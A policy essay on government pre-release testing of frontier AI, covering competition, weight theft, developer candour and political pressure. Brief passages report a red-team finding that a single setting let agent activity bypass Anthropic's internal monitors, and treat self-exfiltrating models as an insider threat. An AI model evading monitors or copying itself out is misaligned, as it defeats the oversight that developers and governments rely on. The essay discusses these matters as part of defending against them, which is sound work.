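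Longer time horizons may not make a model proportionally more useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's estimates with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, a customer who waits 45 days loses much less than the table suggests.

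The table also overstates the damage to research, because it measures what customers can use, not what developers can build. A developer whose model is on hold can still use it to help train the next one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing more of the research. That work would continue during a hold. Delayed revenue and user feedback might slow it a little, but the whole trend would shift by 45 days at most, without becoming permanently flatter.

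Mandatory testing could have only a small effect on research. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. That is between one and two hours for each day of waiting, though the project thinks its model slightly underestimates how long capabilities would be postponed. A hold on release interrupts even less of a developer's work than a delay in training.

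If, as this estimate suggests, six weeks without training the next model delays progress by only a few days, opponents can't easily argue that six weeks without selling a finished one would mean losing a race. But supporters can't claim that a hold would slow the arrival of dangerous AI by much. They have to justify it by what people do during the wait, such as fixing safeguards and warning power companies. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project, argues that blocking dangerous deployments may slow progress too late. The project wants a much broader pause, so the small estimate also helps its case.

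Requiring developers to wait before using new models in their own AI research would slow AI progress far more than delaying release by the same number of days. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait before each new model could be used in AI research would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

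Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the AI Futures Project can both be right, because a delay can set one company back much more than it does the country. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI and waited six weeks alone, it would lose almost half of its lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein similarly point out that a developer taking part in a 90-day review would ship later than one that refused. A law that made both companies wait would leave the lead intact, so their point applies mainly to voluntary testing.

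Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay either. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced it, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before and may have been recovering for other reasons.

### The China argument

The objection that competitors won't wait is stronger internationally, because an American law would not bind Chinese developers. But it applies only if the United States has a small lead and a hold would use up a meaningful part of it.

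Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He runs one of the leading companies and has long warned about China, but the figure is a reasonable starting point. If a 45-day hold delayed everything American developers do, it would cause a one-time loss of between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The lead in what customers can buy might shrink by that much, but the lead in research would shrink by far less, for the reasons above.

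The loss could be smaller still because Chinese developers can't use distillation to copy abilities from an unreleased model, so a hold would delay them a little too. Much of the American advantage comes from computing power, and a hold would not affect that or the US restrictions on exporting the best chips to China.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, and no American agency can delay those releases. Delaying an American model that is no more capable than these may just send its customers to a Chinese competitor. Congress could avoid this by exempting models that are no more dangerous than those already available for download.

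When a model is well ahead of the best Chinese ones, customers have no equal alternative to switch to. But if Amodei's estimate is right, a Chinese company could publish a downloadable model with the same dangerous abilities within a year. A hold cannot prevent that, but American officials can use it to learn what is coming, which gives hospitals and power companies several months to prepare for an attacker who has the downloadable model.

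China has a filing requirement for generative AI services that includes a security assessment before public launch, and its regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Yet opponents also tend to assume that Chinese developers can release whatever they like, and The Next Web reports that AI companies complained about competing with Chinese firms that face "no equivalent requirements". The Chinese review mainly concerns what models say and does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, so it is poor evidence that China checks for the dangers that worry American officials. Still, Chinese companies have come within a year of the American ones while facing a check before public launch.

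People who worry about competition from China can still support holds. Amodei thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and partly for that reason rejects a halt to development, but still wants the government to be able to block releases. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not have a lead that long, so Lifland would seek an agreement with China. A 45-day hold is too short to require such an agreement.

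Safety failures can also make a country lose its lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to use new models if they can't tell how risky the models are. They add that a government with no orderly process is likely to overreact after a serious attack. The June suspension of Fable 5 partly supports their argument. But government testers had examined that model before its launch, so testing alone did not give customers any certainty.

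A clearer example is Boeing, which hurried to develop the 737 MAX to compete with its European rival Airbus and fell behind. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, aviation authorities around the world grounded the plane, with China among the first, and Airbus overtook Boeing as the largest maker of airliners. American law had required the plane to pass government certification, but the Federal Aviation Administration had left much of that work to Boeing's own employees.

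## Does giving models to the government make theft more likely?

If a government tester has its own copy of a model, thieves have a second place to steal it from. But most tests don't require the tester to have a copy, and thieves who broke into a testing agency could take only what developers had given it.

### Five forms of access

Evaluators classify access by how much of a model they can see. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access lets them see some of the numbers behind each answer or retrain the model on their own examples, and white-box access shows them everything inside it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that deeper access makes tests more accurate but puts more secrets at risk. The risk also depends on where the model runs, because testers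 can study its internals on the developer's servers without holding a file that somebody could steal from them.

| Form of access | Tests it adds | What a thief could take from the government |
|---|---|---|
| Remote queries to the finished product | Attacks on the safeguards | A password that works until the developer cancels it |
| Remote queries with safeguards removed | Full measurement of hacking and biology skills | A password to an unprotected model, and records of its dangerous answers |
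| Testing on the developer's premises | Retraining, study of the model's internals, checks of company logs | The testers' notes |
| A secured shared facility | The same tests with classified questions | The weights, if the thief also defeats the developer's controls |
| A full copy held by the agency | Any test at any time, unseen by the developer | The weights and the software that runs them |

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by querying it. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that six China-based firms had used this method, called distillation, on an industrial scale to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Rivals evidently don't need a government tester's password to do this, so stealing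 one would gain them little if the model was already on sale.

The password is more useful to a thief before the model is released, especially if the safeguards are off. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), and evaluators from across government may take part in the tests. If the safeguards were removed, a thief with an evaluator's password could ask the model to attack an electricity company, and no filter would block the request. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting connections only from CAISI's own machines and cutting off any account that sends far more queries than the tests require.

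Grey-box access can also reveal how a developer built its model. Some testers want to see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, which makes their estimates more precise. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used these probabilities to reconstruct the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That is far less than a whole model, but a competitor would like to know such details.

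Testing on the developer's premises avoids most of these problems, since the testers leave with only their notes and what they remember. But the developer controls the machines and can see every question the testers ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says outsiders currently have highly limited access to model internals, source code and training data, generally at the developer's discretion.

A shared facility is a compromise, and the US government already has something like one. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network and serves three nuclear-weapons laboratories. An OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox report quoted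 in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The laboratories use o3 for research, and OpenAI had already released it to the public, so its theft would have done less harm than the theft of an unreleased model. Still, the arrangement shows that a willing developer can move weights into a classified building.

A shared facility could be safer still if the weights were decrypted only inside the chips, and only with keys from both the developer and the government. Neither side could then run or copy the model alone. Charnock and colleagues warn that such systems are not yet efficient enough for very large computations and require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

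### The copy that S.5061 demands

Warner's July bill, S.5061, takes the riskiest approach because it would give the NSA both the weights and the software needed to run them. A thief who stole both could use the model as soon as they had enough chips, without first having to work out the model's structure and write software to run it.

The government may receive copies of the weights, although a developer might argue that "access" means letting officials examine them on the developer's own servers. King & Spalding advise developers to prepare for the "secure transfer of sensitive model assets", and another part of the bill suggests that the NSA would hold copies. The NSA would run a secure test-bed for infrastructure operators, which independent researchers and other federal agencies could also use. These users would only need to send queries, so the NSA could keep the weights away from them,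 but the bill does not require it to.

The NSA could learn some things from its own copy of a model that it could not easily learn on the developer's servers, most importantly how the model handles classified questions. Suppose the NSA knows of a secret flaw in a foreign air-defence system and wants to test whether the model can find it. Asking on the developer's servers would risk revealing the flaw to the company and to anyone who had hacked it. With its own copy, the NSA could also repeat a test months later without asking permission or showing the developer its questions.

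Most other tests do not require a copy of the model's weights. Testers can retrain a model through a remote connection to look for hidden abilities, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can also take a digital fingerprint of the weights and check later that the developer released the version they tested. Even tests that use the classified questions require only a classified computer, and CAISI's agreements already allow testing on those. Congress could therefore make remote access the default and let officials demand the weights only for tests they could not run any other way.

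Section 3 of the bill does not specify how the NSA should store the weights, when it should return or delete them, or whether it may use them for anything besides testing. The NSA's work includes breaking into foreign networks, so it would have a reason to keep a copy of a model that is very good at hacking.

Theft matters less when the developer plans to make a model's weights downloadable anyway. If the weights are due to be published on 1 March, a thief who steals them in early February gets them only a few weeks early. Testers have the strongest reason to want a copy of these models, because they need to find out what anyone who downloads one could do with it. The main danger is that officials might persuade the developer not to publish, but keep a copy on a government server of a model they considered too dangerous to release.

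### The risk from one more copy

As a made-up example, suppose that thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing a model from its developer and a 2% chance of stealing it from a government facility. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − (0.95 × 0.98), or 6.9%. If thieves could use the same software flaw to break into both places, the two thefts would sometimes happen together, and that chance would be closer to 5%.

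The government's copy therefore adds to the risk of theft in this example, even though the government's building is safer, because the developer still has its own copy. Strong government security keeps the added risk small but doesn't reduce the risk of theft from the developer. People who defend handing over weights because the NSA guards secrets better than a company does can overlook this.

How long the government keeps the copy matters more. If it deletes the weights after 21 days, the risk of theft from its copy falls from 2% to about 0.1%, and the total risk is 5.1%.

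Keeping every copy would also create a very attractive target. In the earlier example of five developers releasing 30 models a year, a thief who broke into one developer could take six recent models, but one who broke into a government archive that kept each model for a year could take all 30. With the same invented risks, thieves would steal an average of 1.5 models a year from the developers and 0.6 from the archive. If the government deleted each model after 21 days, it would hold fewer than two at a time, and the average loss from the archive would fall to about 0.03 models a year.

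The total risk can fall only if working with the government makes the developer's own systems safer. If officials' advice cut the developer's risk from 5% to 3%, the total would be 4.9% even if the government kept its copy all year. Trump has already ordered the NSA's AI Security Center and other agencies to help industry improve the security of data centres and advanced AI, in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the government can give this help without taking a copy of the model.

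### Is a classified facility safer than a company?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, including bribery, compromising suppliers and targeting extra, less secure copies. It found that a company could protect its main copy well and still have the model stolen through another copy.

RAND also pointed to two leaks of leading models, both through people the developer had trusted with access. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Neither developer was guarding the weights as closely as the NSA would, but both cases support the worry that sharing copies makes theft more likely.

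The best argument for a classified facility is that companies cannot yet protect weights from the most capable governments. RAND defined five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most top-priority operations by the world's best state hackers. It concluded in 2024 that nobody could reach that level, and that doing so would probably require help from the national-security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to make that level achievable by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

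Their design keeps the weights in a locked enclave inside a single building, cut off from outside networks. A physical limit on how fast data can leave would protect the weights even if the other defences failed. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model. Some developers had much weaker security. Thiergart says in a talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

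Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The government can investigate people's finances and foreign contacts in ways an employer can't. But people it vetted have caused some of its worst leaks. Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, copied a huge number of NSA documents in 2013. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, gave the agency's hacking tools to WikiLeaks, which began publishing details of them in 2017.

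The NSA has also lost hacking tools, which is the closest precedent for losing a model that can hack. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing them in 2016. North Korean hackers used one in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which hit about 200,000 computers in 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals.

Companies' security records are not reassuring. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. He had uploaded more than a thousand files to a personal account over about a year. RAND also mentions earlier break-ins at Google and Microsoft. These cases don't allow a fair comparison of breach rates between governments and companies, because both hide many of their losses and spies can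 go undetected for years.

Weights would probably be safer in an isolated classified facility than at most developers today, but they would not be safer in an ordinary government office. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports warnings from former officials and security experts that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could give AI agents a way into federal networks. The government also depends on companies for much of its security. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud and read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

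A copied model could help with its own theft. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself to outside computers as a kind of insider threat, though their first draft contains no defences specific to it. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a laboratory testing hacking skills on its own copy of a model needs to keep the model in as well as keep intruders out.

### Secrets that leak without the weights

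The Congressional Research Service warned in July that concentrating "possibly sensitive model details and cyber-threat data" in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Executive Order 14409 would bring such material together through early access to models and a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities.

Something similar has already happened to the chemical industry. Plants had to send assessments of their weak points to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so that officials could check their defences against terrorists. In January 2024 hackers broke into the system that held these documents. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken any, but had to warn the plants that they might have.

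For AI, the most dangerous document may be a list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards. Anyone who had it could misuse the public version of the model without stealing the weights. The list becomes much less useful once the developer fixes the flaws, so testers should report them quickly and keep the working attacks only as long as they need them. Test results are also useful to thieves, who could learn from them, for example, which one of 30 models can break into power stations and steal that one.

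Trade secrets are harder to protect, because people can carry them in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways the techniques behind AI progress can leak, including casual conversations and a glance at somebody's screen. The experts consulted for the study thought even unsophisticated adversaries could easily exploit human weaknesses. A copy of a model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce it.

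These techniques are valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a technique that cuts training costs by 20% is worth roughly two and a half months of the industry's progress, and an engineer could explain it in a short conversation.

A tester who moves to a rival developer can pass on such a trick without stealing anything. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several companies could pass one on by accident. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing secrets among separate groups of people, which for a government laboratory could mean a different team for each developer. However, testers learn a lot by comparing models, so somebody would still have to see all the results.

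The simplest protection is for the government not to ask for information its testers don't need. The Congressional Research Service expects companies in the federal programme to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests. Testers may need to know whether a developer removed virology papers from the training data to interpret a low score, but they rarely need to know how it made training 20% cheaper.

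### What protects a developer

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential business information.

Under S.5061, AI incident reports and threat information shared by companies are explicitly exempt from public-records requests. The bill has no such exemption for the weights and software that companies would have to hand over for testing, but the general exemption in public-records law would almost certainly cover them. The bill also lets the NSA limit what researchers publish from the test-bed to protect companies' proprietary information.

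These rules deal with disclosure, but the larger danger is a break-in. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries take when they admit auditors, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the job requires, records of every file opened, and escorts for visitors. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can refuse to share its model until the government accepts such terms. If the law required developers to share, they would lose that bargaining power, so Congress would have to write the terms into the statute. At a minimum, S.5061 needs to require the government to delete the weights by a deadline and to tell the developer immediately about a break-in.

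A developer whose model was stolen from the NSA might also find it hard to get compensation. The government is generally immune from lawsuits over its officials' policy judgements, and a court might decide that these include decisions about how to guard a facility. Congress could make the government liable for stolen weights, up to a fixed amount. The money would not cover the harm if a hostile state stole the model, but an agency that had to pay for losing a model would have a reason to ask for fewer copies.

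## Would compulsion make developers less candid with testers?

Testers find more if the developer tells them where to look. A developer knows which safeguards failed in its own tests, which results surprised its staff and which records are incomplete. Opponents of a power to delay releases argue that developers would tell testers less, or avoid running tests that might reveal problems, because anything they volunteered could delay a product and cost them money.

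The argument is weak against a law that requires access but lets the developer set the release date, and stronger against a voluntary system in which officials can use another law to stop a release, as Commerce did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

### What testers learn only from developers

In March 2026 an employee of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found, in which changing a single software setting made Anthropic's system mislabel an agent's activity, so that the activity bypassed the monitors. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging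 Face break-in. They had to ask OpenAI how it had put together the data it gave them, and then had to ask for a fuller set of transcripts. The visit was planned for two days but took six.

Even if a law requires a developer to hand over transcripts, it can't easily make an engineer mention a gap in them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other ways to keep information from testers, such as giving them a weaker version of the model, making little effort to draw out its dangerous abilities, or not running the relevant tests. Testers can check whether they have the right version, but if nobody ran a test, there are no results for them to find.

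### Why silence can backfire

Economists have one good reason to doubt that firms would keep quiet. Suppose five developers have models with risk scores from 1 (safest) to 5, and each can either prove its score or say nothing. If all five are silent, officials assume each model has the average score, 3. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 therefore gain by proving theirs. Officials then know that the silent ones average 4, so the developer with a 3 proves its score, and after that the one with a 4. Officials can then infer that the last silent developer has a 5. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out this result in 1981.

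Real markets only partly follow it. Alan Mathios found in 2000 that before American law required nutrition labels, all the low-fat salad dressings he studied had them, while most of the fattier dressings did not. Many shoppers evidently did not treat a missing label as a warning. Silence also protects a firm when outsiders can't tell whether it has any information to hide.

Government testers are harder to fool than shoppers, because they can ask whether the developer ran a particular test, and lying to a federal official is a crime. If they can also delay release until they are satisfied, a developer with a safe model has good reason to show them its results. A power to delay would therefore make developers more forthcoming with good results, so the concern that compulsion would make them less candid applies to bad results.

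### Why a developer might prefer not to know

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Polinsky and Shavell modelled firms that can choose whether to investigate their products. Requiring a firm to disclose what it already knows makes consumers better off. But firms investigate more when they may keep bad news to themselves, so voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall.

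An example with invented figures shows how this works. A developer is deciding whether to run a $1 million test on a new model. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which the test would certainly reveal. Fixing the flaw before release costs $10 million. Releasing the model with the flaw costs the developer $40 million in lost customers and repairs. If the developer has to report the flaw, officials suspend the release, which costs another $40 million.

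| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% × $40 million | $4 million |
| Test, with no duty to report | $1 million + 10% × $10 million | $2 million |
| Test, with a duty to report | $1 million + 10% × ($10 million + $40 million) | $6 million |

A developer that is allowed to keep the results private runs the test and fixes any flaw, but one that must report them is better off not testing. If the flaw would also do $500 million of harm to other people, the duty to report raises those people's expected loss from zero to $50 million.

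The result depends on who pays for the harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the damage its product does, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) concluded in an earlier version of their paper that the two disclosure rules then have the same effect, but they found that this is not true under ordinary negligence law. In the example, a developer strictly liable for the $500 million would expect to lose $54 million by not testing, so it would test under either rule.

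The case for letting developers keep test results secret also depends on their fixing the flaws they find. If releasing a flawed model would cost the developer only $5 million, it would not spend $10 million on a repair. It would then gain nothing from finding the flaw, so it would not test even if it could keep the result secret. Secrecy therefore works best for flaws that would embarrass the developer and worst for flaws that mainly hurt other people, which are the flaws that justify government testing.

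Other economic models give different answers. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure makes people gather too much information, and that sellers should have to disclose what they learn. But some of the information in his model is only foreknowledge, which helps whoever has it without making anything more valuable, whereas learning that an AI model can black out a city lets people prevent the blackout. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that a duty to disclose no longer gives the best possible outcome when sellers know more than buyers even before they investigate, which describes AI developers well. The theory shows that the danger is real but doesn't measure how large it is.

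### How developers reacted to the June directive

The directive seemed a poor reward for candour, since two governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, as CEPA (2026), a policy institute, pointed out. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), an anonymous "cyber legal expert" asked why, if Anthropic thought the government's tests were inaccurate, any future developer would "want to do anything to collaborate with the US government". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, predicted that companies would "have to perform for decision makers and hope they make the cut". Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for* (2026) warned that companies might stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so could trigger enforcement.

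*The Shift*, a forecast by the security company Recorded Future, predicted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would instead keep working closely with the government to avoid another surprise order. The case supports this view, because officials acted on a report from Amazon, not on anything Anthropic had volunteered. Silence would not have protected Anthropic, and officials might have reacted more calmly if Anthropic had already told them about the weakness.

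Developers' behaviour since June also fits the forecast better than the warnings. Anthropic promised to share more with the government. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic responded by searching its own records, which suggests it wanted to know about any problems there. Still, OpenAI could hardly have kept an attack on another company secret for long, and outsiders cannot count the warnings that developers never gave. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted on 13 October that the government's testing framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not see what protection it gave a developer that admitted a problem.

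Developers have been most open with outsiders who can't stop a release. According to Charnock and colleagues, Altman has joined Amodei in promising to let in embedded evaluators. This is what we would expect if compulsion made developers less candid, but private evaluators also appeal to developers for other reasons, such as confidentiality agreements that the developers help to write.

Voluntary reviews have their own problems with candour. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission a review when they expect it to go well. They also point out that reviews create legal risks. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court made the company hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. Developers can avoid this risk by refusing a voluntary review, and compulsory access would remove that incentive to refuse.

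*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) identifies a risk of candour that comes from rivals rather than regulators. A company that warns the public about a dangerous ability also hints at how far its research has got, and a rival may respond by investing sooner. In Ding's model, paying companies to issue warnings leads to more warnings but makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. A confidential report to the government would mostly avoid this, but OpenAI's blueprint would have developers publish CAISI's findings.

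### What aviation learned

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes names before sharing anything. The FAA also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

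Protecting people who report their own violations works better when they also expect to be caught. In the 1980s the FAA's computers began to detect automatically when aircraft flew too close together, and Michal Tamuz found in 1987 that reports to NASA then increased. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that American industrial plants were more likely to report their own environmental violations if they had recently received attention from inspectors, and if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. These findings suggest that candour does not require a purely voluntary system.

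Accident investigation is also separate from regulation. In 1974 Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Transportation Department, partly so it could criticise the department's regulators. The board can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline, and nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But it can compel companies to produce evidence. By its own count, regulators and companies adopt more than four-fifths of its recommendations.

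A confidential reporting system like the one for pilots would be harder to set up for AI. Removing names protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but an expert could often guess which of about five frontier developers had written a report. A pilot who reports a mistake loses nothing when the FAA responds by redrawing a confusing chart. An AI developer mainly fears a delay to its product, and officials can't promise to ignore a serious danger just because the developer reported it.

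### Which remedies would help

| Remedy | What it discourages | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Protected disclosure | Keeping quiet for fear of fines, lawsuits or publicity | The cost of the delay |
| Separating the tester from the decider | Treating every conversation with testers as a legal risk | Serious findings still reach the decider |
| A duty to test | Avoiding bad news | Half-hearted tests |
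| Penalties for concealment | Hiding known results | Deliberate ignorance |
| Whistleblower protection | Hiding results and weakening tests | Flaws that no employee knows about |

Legal protection should cover testing as well as reporting the results. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) noted that a company might face criminal penalties if its model worked out secret information about nuclear weapons, even if the company was testing for that danger. A law could exempt such tests and prevent a developer's reports from being used as evidence in court. Victims could still sue using facts they obtained elsewhere, which would preserve most of the developer's incentive to fix its product.

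The law can also shorten the delay for developers that report flaws themselves. In the example, the developer runs the test if a suspension for a self-reported flaw costs it less than $20 million, half the original figure. Congress could shorten the delay without ignoring any danger. Under a 45-day hold, a developer that reported a flaw on the first day could fix it while the tests continued, and might lose no extra time. If it said nothing and testers found the flaw on day 40, officials could extend the hold. This would reward early candour only if testers were good enough at finding flaws to make silence risky.

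Separating the tester from the decider is hard. The Atlantic Council would have CAISI test models and let Commerce's export-control bureau restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. That would prevent another order based largely on a phone call, but a developer would still know that what it told CAISI might end up in the finding. But if CAISI could never pass anything on, its staff might have to watch a developer release a model they knew to be dangerous. A reasonable compromise would be to require CAISI to report any danger above a published threshold and keep everything else confidential, so engineers could discuss ordinary weaknesses freely. The Atlantic Council adds that the thresholds for review should not depend on what firms volunteer, since a developer could then escape review by saying less.

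Only a duty to test deals directly with developers that would rather not know what a test would find. In the United States, people selling older homes must tell buyers about any lead paint they know of but don't have to look for it, so an owner who suspects a problem has a reason not to check. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes more generally that a seller can escape liability by disclosing information or by never acquiring it. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents has the same weakness, because a developer that watched its agents less closely would have less to report. In the example, an expected fine of more than $2 million for skipping the test would make the developer run it. Officials would also need to repeat some tests to catch developers that ran them badly.

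When testing is mandatory, penalties for concealment do more good than harm. Compulsion alone does not prevent concealment. The FAA had the power to refuse approval of the 737 MAX, but it still did not get the truth about the plane's software in time. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation, to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software.

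Employees are the most likely to know about a hidden result. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, staff and contracted evaluators at AI companies had no whistleblower protection in 2024, and many had signed agreements not to disclose what they knew. California's SB 53 now protects employees who work on a developer's most serious risks, but not outside contractors. Financial rewards may also encourage employees to come forward. A 2010 study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the corporate frauds it examined in American health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but 14% in industries without such rewards. A similar reward for reporting a concealed test result would make concealment much riskier, because a developer would have to trust everyone who had seen the result.

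## Could release authority be used to control what models say?

An official who can delay a release can ask the developer for changes unrelated to safety. Millions of people ask AI models about elections, wars and vaccines, so a politician may care more about the answers than about the risk of a cyberattack.

An official could use release authority to change a model's answers without issuing an order. Suppose that on 20 February an official tells the developer in the earlier example that its model is unfair to the president, and that the safety review would go more smoothly if the developer fixed this. A 45-day delay could cost a large developer about $210 million, so even a one-in-200 chance of that delay is an expected loss of about $1.05 million. If changing the answers costs $1 million, the developer saves money on average by agreeing. A cautious developer might change the answers before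 anyone asked.

Governments can also openly write political criteria into the rules, or apply a genuine safety rule strictly to developers they dislike and leniently to others. Critics can read an open rule and challenge it in court. Informal pressure leaves less evidence, and selective enforcement may leave almost none, because each decision can look reasonable by itself.

### Political tests in China and India

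China openly regulates what models say. Its 2023 measures require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. A technical standard from February 2024 turns this into a test. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, the first group of which is violations of core socialist values. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of these questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. But it can refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions on subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse to discuss politics.

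The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Chinese officials were also testing companies' models. An employee of one developer said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, so the company asked its peers what to change. The model took months and a second attempt to pass. If this account is typical, the filing requirement works much like licensing, and vague criteria make developers guess what officials want.

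Democratic governments can also be tempted to use release authority to control what models say. In February 2024 Google's Gemini told a user in India that some experts had described policies of the prime minister, Narendra Modi, as fascist. A minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. About a week later the government told platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indians. It dropped the requirement within two weeks, after start-ups protested. The timing doesn't prove that Gemini's answer caused the rule, but the requirement would have given officials a way to punish such answers.

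### The "woke AI" order

In the United States, the closest thing to an explicit content rule applies to models the government buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that models should not favour. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately, but had a duty not to buy biased ones.

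The White House budget office issued detailed instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until early March 2026 to comply, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay for removing its model. Vendors can show compliance largely by handing over documents, such as usage policies and descriptions of how they built and tested the model.

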